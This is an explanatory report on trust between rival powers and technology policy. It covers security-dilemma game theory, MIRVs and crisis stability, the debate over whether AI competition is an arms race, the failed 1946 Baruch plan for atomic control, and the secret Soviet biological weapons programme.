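# Trust between powerful actors and AI policy: how technology choices alter international stability

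## What trust between rivals means and how technology changes it

In the study of international politics, trust between rivals means one actor's estimate of how likely another is to prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the first actor's restraint. Two governments that dislike each other can still each judge that the other would rather both hold back from a weapon than build it alone. Technology policy affects this trust because others treat an actor's decision to build, release, withhold, export or weaponise a technology as evidence about that actor. They then respond, sometimes by racing to build the same thing. This happened with atomic energy in the 1940s, biology in later decades and artificial intelligence in the 2020s. All three are dual-use technologies, with both civilian and military uses, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

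This report follows the political scientist Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, in calling a side trustworthy if it is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" and untrustworthy if it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". Mistrust in this sense is easy to confuse with error. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish it from two kinds of error: "misperception", which is seeing a rival's action wrongly, and "misunderstanding", which is not knowing what the rival saw or how far it trusts you. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans saw no departure from existing policy, while China saw a significant escalation. A government that does not know how its rival saw its last move will also misjudge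 the reply.

### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, named the central problem the security dilemma. When groups such as states live side by side with no authority above them, each worries about attack and gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst in turn. This can happen even if none of them wants conquest.

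The measures a state takes to protect itself often threaten other states, a problem with few parallels in private life. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain before the First World War, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any other country's coast, cut its trade or isolate its colonies. In Jervis's view, Germany's fleet really was a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

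A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's objections as proof of bad intent. This makes the security dilemma worse. Jervis's example is the 1949 US Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson responded to the suggestion that another country might feel threatened by quoting a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Faulty inferences of this kind are central to the account in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, in which states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because their leaders misread each other's motives and dismiss cooperative signals.

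Jervis also acknowledges the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, partly because they thought the First World War had been an avoidable accident. Their policy suited a country that was content with the existing order, which Germany was not.

### When does restraint pay?

A simple game shows how much trust a state needs and why technology changes that amount. Two rivals must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a new weapon. The table lists what each outcome is worth to a state, using invented numbers.

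| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but each fears restraining while its rival races, which is worth 0. Let *p* be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race even though it would prefer mutual restraint, and its rival may be racing for the same reason.

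Changing one payoff at a time gives the following:

| Change to the game | Restraint is worth | Racing is worth | Restraint pays if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4*p* | 2 + *p* | 2/3 |
| Restraining alone costs more (−4, not 0) | 8*p* − 4 | 2 + *p* | 6/7 |
| Early warning softens the loss (1, not 0) | 1 + 3*p* | 2 + *p* | 1/2 |
| Racing alone pays more (5, not 3) | 4*p* | 2 + 3*p* | no value is enough |

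A state that puts its rival's chance of restraint at 70 per cent holds back in the original game. If a new weapon makes restraining alone a catastrophe, the same state races, even though its opinion of its rival hasn't changed. Early warning has the opposite effect, because it gives a state time to catch up if the rival cheats. Jervis thinks the fear of restraining alone drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A country that no surprise attack can destroy need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. He recalls the American argument over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. They disagreed about how much a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not, which is the top-right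 payoff in the first table.

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by exploiting the other whatever the other does. Even a state that feels certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. The original game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Better information about the rival can produce restraint in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma that two states play once. There, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance through penalties for cheating, through verification (checking whether a promise is being kept) that makes cheating unprofitable, or through repeated dealings in which a state that cheats loses future cooperation. A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will offer reassurance to a rival that still gains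 by racing.

Trust also has to be mutual. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze a version of the game in which everybody knows that one state is trustworthy, but that state strongly doubts the other. The trustworthy state races out of fear, and the other expects this and races too, whatever it would have preferred. Even ample trust does not guarantee peace when the two states choose simultaneously, because each will race if it expects the other to.

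Restraint requires less trust if one state can go first and the other can observe its choice. Under the original payoffs, if the first state restrains itself, it gets 4 from a rival that prefers mutual restraint and follows, and 0 from an exploitative rival that races. If the first state races, its rival does too, and it gets 2. The first state therefore needs to see at least a 1/2 chance that its rival prefers mutual restraint. But if such a rival mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten and races in response, the required probability rises to 5/9. If the mistake happens one time in four, the requirement is back to 2/3, and going first no longer helps. So it matters how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology (its distinguishability). Inspections can give a clearer view, but they may also reveal weaknesses that a rival can exploit, which is the transparency-security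 trade-off.

The effects of a misreading depend on who knows about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat their game many times, with the two states taking turns to go first. If both learn of every misreading, two trustworthy states eventually recognise each other as trustworthy and settle into peace. If only the observer knows what it thinks it saw, a single error can start a long or permanent conflict, because the state that behaved well cannot tell whether the hostile reply was a mistake or a sign of bad intent. The result assumes that each state cares only about the current round, which is a strong simplification. Still, it qualifies Kydd's reassuring finding that conflicts between two states that both want only security should be a small share of the total. It also suggests a use for confidence-building measures such as hotlines and notice of tests, which let a state find out that its rival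 misread it without requiring either to give up any weapons.

### Promises and signals

Promises of restraint can fail even when both sides prefer restraint and their leaders are clear-headed, as Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He criticises arguments that stop at the security dilemma because, although one state's arms may well frighten another, that alone does not explain why the two cannot strike a deal.

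Fearon finds two explanations for war persuasive. The first is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it to get a better bargain. The second is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the promiser may later gain by breaking it. (He also considers disputes over indivisible things, but thinks these are rarer than they look, since states can usually trade one issue against another.) With no authority above them to enforce a contract, states cannot bind themselves or future governments to use a weapon only in defence.

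Commitment problems are worst when power is shifting. In another example with invented numbers, two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps everything. One state has a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to it. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the full 100 this year. Next year the rival will be stronger and will have no reason to concede more than 10, which is what the declining state could then expect from fighting (0.2 × 100 − 10). Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to the declining state, so it attacks.

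Both states would have been better off with a deal that gave the declining state 175 over the two years and left the rising state 25, since the rising state can expect only 10 from war. The only obstacle is that nobody can enforce the deal's second year. Much depends on the size and speed of the shift in power. If the declining state's chances of winning start at five in ten, fighting now is worth only 90 to it, and the two can live with an unenforced peace. An attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as in the first case, is called a preventive attack. The fear behind it would be greatest if a technology seemed likely to give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others lastingly.

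A state's words reveal little about whether it can be trusted, since an exploitative state would say the same things. A costly signal is an act that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Kydd built this idea into what he called the reassurance game, in which two states choose twice between restraint and aggression. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that a state that shows restraint in the first round takes a risk, but it learns what kind of state its rival is and can act on that knowledge in the second. This can be worth the risk for two trustworthy states even when they start out too suspicious to cooperate if there were only one round.

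In the earlier game, moving from a mutual race to mutual restraint raises a trustworthy state's payoff by 2, from 2 to 4. Winning the rival's trust raises an exploiter's payoff by 3, from 2 to 5, because it can then race alone. To distinguish the two types, a signal must therefore reduce an exploiter's payoff by more than a trustworthy state's. If it reduced both by the same amount, a loss above 3, large enough to deter the exploiter, would also deter the trustworthy state.

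Mikhail Gorbachev made gestures of roughly this kind. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions far more than one that was not. Kydd treats Gorbachev's unilateral steps in these years as his main case of successful reassurance. But the Soviet economy was in serious trouble by then, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether Moscow was revealing its intentions or saving money.

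Small steps are the usual alternative to dramatic ones. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check on the other and lose little if the other cheats, and *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* gives similar advice. This advice is in tension with the logic of costly signals, because a step that requires little sacrifice from an honest state may also require little from a dishonest one. Small steps are therefore better at protecting the side that takes them than at showing the other side whether it is honest. They are most useful when the relationship is long and cheating at any point would forfeit much future cooperation.

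### Crisis stability and missiles with several warheads

Some weapons make war more likely, even if neither government changes its opinion of the other, because they reward striking first. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. How rivals behave in a crisis depends on whether it is better to strike or to absorb a blow. Jervis separates this from arms races, whose speed depends on whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attack.

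Nuclear missiles illustrate the difference. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses all 1,000 of its missiles to destroy 500, and the victim still has 500. A smaller attack also uses two missiles for each one it destroys. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left, carrying 999 warheads. The break-even point is two warheads per missile, and above that the side that fires first has the advantage.

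This is dangerous even if neither side is aggressive. Each knows that it could lose every silo if it waits, and that the other is making the same calculation. In terms of the earlier game, the payoff for restraining alone has fallen, so restraint requires more trust.

These weapons are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The United States deployed its first MIRVed missile, the Minuteman III, in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. In May 1972, the two signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I), which restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both governments had proposed a ban on MIRVs, each on terms the other would not accept. The United States, which was ahead, wanted to stop testing and deployment, with on-site inspections.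 The Soviet Union refused inspections and offered to stop production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up under a production ban that the Americans could not verify. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy on the talks as national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully.

The silo arithmetic overstates the temptation to strike first because it leaves out bombers, submarines, failed launches, and the chance that the victim would fire on warning. Submarines matter most. Technology lowered the danger at sea during the same years that it raised the danger in the silos. A missile on a hidden submarine can destroy cities in retaliation, but it is a poor weapon against other hidden submarines, so Jervis argues that each side can build as many as it likes without threatening the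 other's ability to strike back.

### Is AI competition an arms race?

In an arms race, in the strict sense, rivals build up military capability in response to one another, faster than normal modernisation. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that specialists tend to reject the label for AI competition in general, though journalists and politicians often use it. They reject it mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy rather than a weapon. Many of these specialists prefer "technology race". They accept that such a race could include an arms race in military applications.

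The objection is partly right. A company that builds a better translation system or a better tool for finding drugs can gain without making anyone else less secure, and its rivals' customers may gain too. A government that treats all such work as an arms race assumes that the other side's progress is always its own loss, which leads it into something like the last row of the table. But AI is general-purpose, so the same models, chips and engineers can serve a bank or an air force. A foreign observer who sees a country's computing capacity double cannot tell how much of the increase is civilian, and may respond to the total. Civilian investment could then feed a military race that neither government intended to start.

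The label "arms race" fits military AI better. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that arms-race dynamics are already observable, and that smaller wars are likely to speed them up by demonstrating AI on the battlefield and spreading it to other armies. These are qualitative judgements about direction. They do not include an estimate of how much faster anyone is building than they otherwise would, which is the comparison that the strict definition of an arms race depends on.

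Competition can be dangerous without meeting the definition. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with features of a patent race. In this model, spending on safety can increase overall risk because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether arms races cause war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 that took place during an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the two world wars as many separate cases. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different measures and found that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, while about three quarters of the wars came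 without such a build-up. Susan Sample later found a link before the Second World War but little sign of one after it, when nuclear weapons had made war between the strongest states far more destructive.

Even a firm correlation between arms races and war would not show that the races cause the wars. States that expect to fight each other buy weapons, so hostility may produce both the race and the war. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely. But he also argues that a state which wants only security may still be right to race, for example when attack is easier than defence or when a new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete.

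Jervis's comparison of the two world wars supports this. Before 1914 most decision-makers believed that attack had the advantage and that a war would be short, so states reacted sharply to one another's military spending and, once war seemed likely, their armies hurried to move first. Trench warfare later showed that they were wrong about the advantage. In the 1930s Britain and France expected defence to dominate, so they armed with less urgency and did not consider striking first, while Germany spent its money on finding a way around their defences. Kempkey and colleagues leave open whether new military AI systems will favour attack or defence, which they say partly determines whether faster competition makes a great-power war more likely.

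## Atomic energy: the 1946 plan for international control

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under an international body and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan, and the talks at the United Nations failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts the number of nuclear weapons at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959.

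The United States made the offer partly because officials believed its monopoly would not last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science policy, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow to a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Americans wanted the commission to work in stages, completing each before starting the next. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the Soviet Union accepted the stages mainly in exchange for tying the commission closely to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto. Negotiations later deadlocked mainly over the stages and the veto.

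### Safe and dangerous activities

A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked five consultants to work out what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, a ban on bombs policed by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it.

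The 1946 plan did not rely on inspection alone, mainly because civilian and bomb programmes use the same mines, plants and reactors through most of their stages. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a government meant to do with its uranium. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, checking people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. As long as each nation ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and would have a motive to cheat first.

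The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should own and run everything dangerous, and license the rest. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon.

| Dangerous: for the Authority alone | Safe: open to nations and companies under licence |
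|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors running on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

Ownership by the Authority would make cheating much easier to recognise. The consultants could not make military and civilian uranium look different, so they proposed a law allowing only the Authority to mine uranium. An inspector who found any other uranium mine would then know it was illegal without having to ask what it was for.

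The scheme had two weak points. The first was its reliance on denatured fuel, which the consultants believed would be useless in a bomb until someone removed an added substance. They thought a state would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one power reactor into a few weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is not technically possible. The second weak point was that a government could seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries so that none would gain much from a seizure. They estimated that other countries would have about a year's warning and expected them to respond with war.

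### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch thought a year's warning was too little, and feared it might be only three months. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them. He also left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

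Baruch's demand to remove the veto over penalties reversed American policy. The United States had insisted on a veto when governments drafted the UN Charter because it would not let others order its forces into battle. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues opposed Baruch's penalties as unworkable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act anyway, even to declare war. The demand therefore added little to American security, but it would have removed the Soviet Union's main legal protection at the UN, where America and its allies could outvote it.

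Baruch changed the penalties more than the order of steps. The consultants had already put control of uranium first. Acheson's committee had pressed them to add a section on stages, and they did so reluctantly because they feared it would signal distrust. But Acheson's covering letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch specified that it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only after the controls and punishments were working.

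Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and a control system would follow. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

### Who gives up what, and when?

The next table sets out the American order and what each side risked if the process stopped partway.

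| Step | What each side gives up | If the process stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negotiation | The United States explains the theory needed to judge the plan | A capable rival might save up to one year out of five |
| 2. Control of uranium | All countries reveal their deposits and mines | The United States knows much more about the Soviet programme and still has its bombs |
| 3. International plants | The United States hands over plants and know-how, and the Authority builds plants elsewhere | A host country could seize a plant and make a bomb in about a year |
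| 4. Disposal | The United States gives up its bombs | The United States has lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army |

Most of the Soviet risk came at step 2. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both at once under the plan. The Americans would then decide whether to continue with the plan, while still holding their bombs, factories, bombers and bases. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

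Soviet leaders also had to consider that the United States might launch a preventive attack. Several American generals favoured one in these years, as did the philosopher Bertrand Russell in at least some speeches. The United States was badly placed to attack. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where to aim them, though inspections would have revealed some targets.

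The Soviet order of steps shifted the risk to the United States, which had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army. Bush had warned that giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. If Moscow then refused to agree on controls, it would have its army and a secret bomb programme. Wu reports that Soviet negotiators admitted they could not guarantee a second agreement. Dismantling the bombs would also have been reversible, because both sides wanted to keep the nuclear fuel, and a country with the fuel and the know-how could build them again.

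The smaller steps that Jervis recommends would have helped only in part. The United States could have given up its bombs a few at a time and stopped if the Soviet Union cheated, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back the location of a mine or reactor once it had revealed it. This is a commitment problem like the one Fearon describes, because neither side could credibly promise not to use the advantage it would gain partway through the plan.

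### What the two sides did during the talks

On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, American forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They set off another underwater on 25 July. The navy had wanted the tests since 1945 to learn how atomic bombs would affect ships, and Soviet observers attended. But *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that the first explosion had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. The United States kept making bombs, and *Pravda* asked why Baruch's plan allowed this through most of the transition to international control. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

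A pause in production would have been a costly signal of American sincerity, though Moscow would have found it hard to check.

American secrecy affected allies too. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain and Canada off from American atomic secrets, although both had worked on the wartime project. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which open talks might have exposed.

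The Soviet Union had been spying on the bomb project since wartime. Igor Kurchatov, its chief atomic scientist, drew up requests for technical information and assessed what the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others supplied, according to a history of Soviet intelligence published by the Wilson Center. News that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring became public in February 1946, while the consultants were at work. Historians disagree about how far the spying hardened American policy, but it gave opponents of sharing a concrete reason to doubt Soviet good faith. Soviet leaders could reply that their wartime ally had hidden the project from them.

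At the end of December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

### Why did the plan fail?

Some historians think Stalin would have refused any plan. He ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused the programme. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 the two men added international inspection to their proposals after Americans criticised them for leaving it out. Holloway thinks they wanted a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan to deny America any political gain from its monopoly, and may not have thought agreement possible or desirable.

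Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The refusal was therefore partly a judgement about the United States, and Truman's letter suggests that the judgement was reasonable. The crash programme shows that Stalin wanted a bomb while America had one, but not what he would have done if America had disarmed.

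A second explanation is that the plan failed because of its terms. Baruch spent much of the negotiation arguing over a veto that mattered little, and Truman soon regretted appointing him. Better terms might have made a Soviet refusal more embarrassing, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that they would have produced a treaty. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about.

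The third explanation is that distrust made any sequence of steps unsafe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute such failures to a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, an agreement survives only if some level of inspection is likely enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting side a dangerous military advantage. A 1951 CIA report found that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets.

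In 1987 the two countries agreed to abolish their land-based intermediate-range missiles, after American officials had devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of others. The treaty fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, but it is only a partial test because Gorbachev was by then in power and wanted different things. For 1946, the third explanation seems the strongest because it accounts for the refusals on both sides, though Stalin's ambitions and Baruch's terms made agreement even harder.

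### The inspected nuclear trade

Governments later built something close to the system that the consultants had rejected, in which nations own their nuclear plants and outsiders inspect them. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which nuclear powers would share material and technology for civilian use through an international agency. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that this would spread the means of making bombs, but the Soviet Union still helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency opened in 1957 and began inspecting civilian reactors in the following years.

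The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made such inspections, known as safeguards, much more common. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. This avoided the problem of 1946, because no nuclear power had to give up its bombs before it could trust the inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in stopping other states from getting the bomb.

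The consultants' fears about inspection proved partly right. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Iraq hid a large weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later gained wider rights to look for undeclared sites. Far fewer countries have built bombs than could have, although this is also partly due to alliances and American pressure.

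### Does this history apply to AI?

Writers on AI draw several lessons from the 1946 plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening technology can win official support for radical proposals, but that this support may be shallow. They also conclude that secrecy can damage both policy and trust. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will see a plan as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control. Any offer by a leading AI state to reassure its rivals would also have to settle who gives up what first.

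Critics answer that the technologies differ too much. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled early atomic energy. By 1946 the world had also seen Hiroshima, while experts still disagree about the gravest risks from AI. Verification would be harder too. The consultants' plan relied on controlling uranium, which every bomb needed and which had few other important uses. Some researchers see advanced chips as the equivalent for AI, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But as Sastry and colleagues point out, chips give off no detectable radiation, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Chips also have so many civilian uses that owning them would not be a warning sign the way an unauthorised uranium mine would have been.

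Zaidi and Dafoe describe another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that bears on trust. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more warheads, so it can eventually stop building them. They see no such stopping point for AI. If they are right, the mutual vulnerability that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible may be harder to reach.

Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even if it supplies no model to copy, because it gives researchers concepts, widens the range of policies they consider and shows what is unlikely to work. Learning what is unlikely to work depends on knowing why the 1946 plan failed. If its unfair terms were to blame, a leading AI state should offer better ones. If Stalin would have refused any terms, better ones would have changed little, and the lesson for AI depends on whether today's governments are more willing to accept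 limits than he was. If the order of steps was the obstacle, the most useful work is finding technical ways to check a rival's promises without exposing its secrets.

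## Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up an advantage before it could trust the other. The United States acted first on biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would end its offensive programme and keep only defensive research, and he asked for nothing in return. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

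### The 1972 convention

The United States disposed of its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and began converting its weapons laboratories to civilian work. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty that would deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two superpowers then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

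The convention bans biological weapons and any stock of germs or toxins that has no protective or peaceful purpose. It cannot ban the germs themselves, because vaccine makers and hospital laboratories also grow them. An outsider therefore has to judge a laboratory's purpose, a difficulty the Acheson-Lilienthal report had tried to avoid with uranium. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

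The United States accepted such weak terms partly because it saw little military value in biological weapons. They act slowly, their effects depend on the weather, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need them to deter an attack. American officials expected to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928 and was faltering by the late 1960s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the decision to rebuild it around genetic engineering was made between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg dates the Communist Party leadership's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed. The new programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Its scientists tried to make germs deadlier, hardier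 and resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. Seven or eight plants could start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly answered to the military, did much of this work. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements, so new fermentation plants did not look unusual.

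In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Leitenberg found that Politburo records prove he knew. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* describes internal documents in which officials decided to continue the concealment after the defection. Gorbachev was deceiving the West about the programme in the same years that his troop withdrawals were reassuring it about Soviet conventional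 forces.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. According to The Irish Times' *Bitter legacy of Soviet Union's germ warfare research*, he also acknowledged that a leak from a secret weapons unit had caused the fatal outbreak. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological sites, but the talks on visits ended in 1996 without success. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. In 2022 it became the first country to take a complaint under the convention to the Security Council, accusing the United States of secret weapons work in Ukraine. The Council rejected its call for an investigation.

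### What did Soviet officials believe about the American renunciation?

Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former scientists from the secret Soviet laboratories, and all of them recalled briefings in which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the American renunciation was a fraud and that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In a common version of the story, the work had moved from army laboratories to universities and companies. Americans could hardly disprove this, because the army laboratories would be empty whether or not the story was true.

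In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former weapons laboratories that the United States was turning over to cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, so the building was much as the army had left it, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. A presentation from CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research centre, describes the Soviet officials invited to the converted sites as "dismissive, disdainful". The visit came too late to influence Moscow's decision to expand, but it shows that a tour of one building could prove little.

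American intelligence agencies made the renunciation harder to believe. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. By then they had spanned most of the period when Soviet leaders were making up their minds. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

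The two leading historians of the programme have given different accounts of the deception's effect. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that Soviet anthrax work may have expanded massively as a result. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He notes that Communist Party papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, but those papers begin some fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. The two views are compatible, since false reports could have expanded some of the work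 without being the reason for the programme.

The top leaders' beliefs are harder to establish, because Russia still keeps the papers on the decision secret. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had really ended its programme, but may not have passed this on. The suspicion that the Americans had a hidden programme gave two other men a convenient argument. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet genetics, which decades of political interference had left far behind the West. He reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs but that one weapon would win full support. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, had to defend it against officers who considered it useless. This account relies on interviews and a good deal of inference about what each man would have said.

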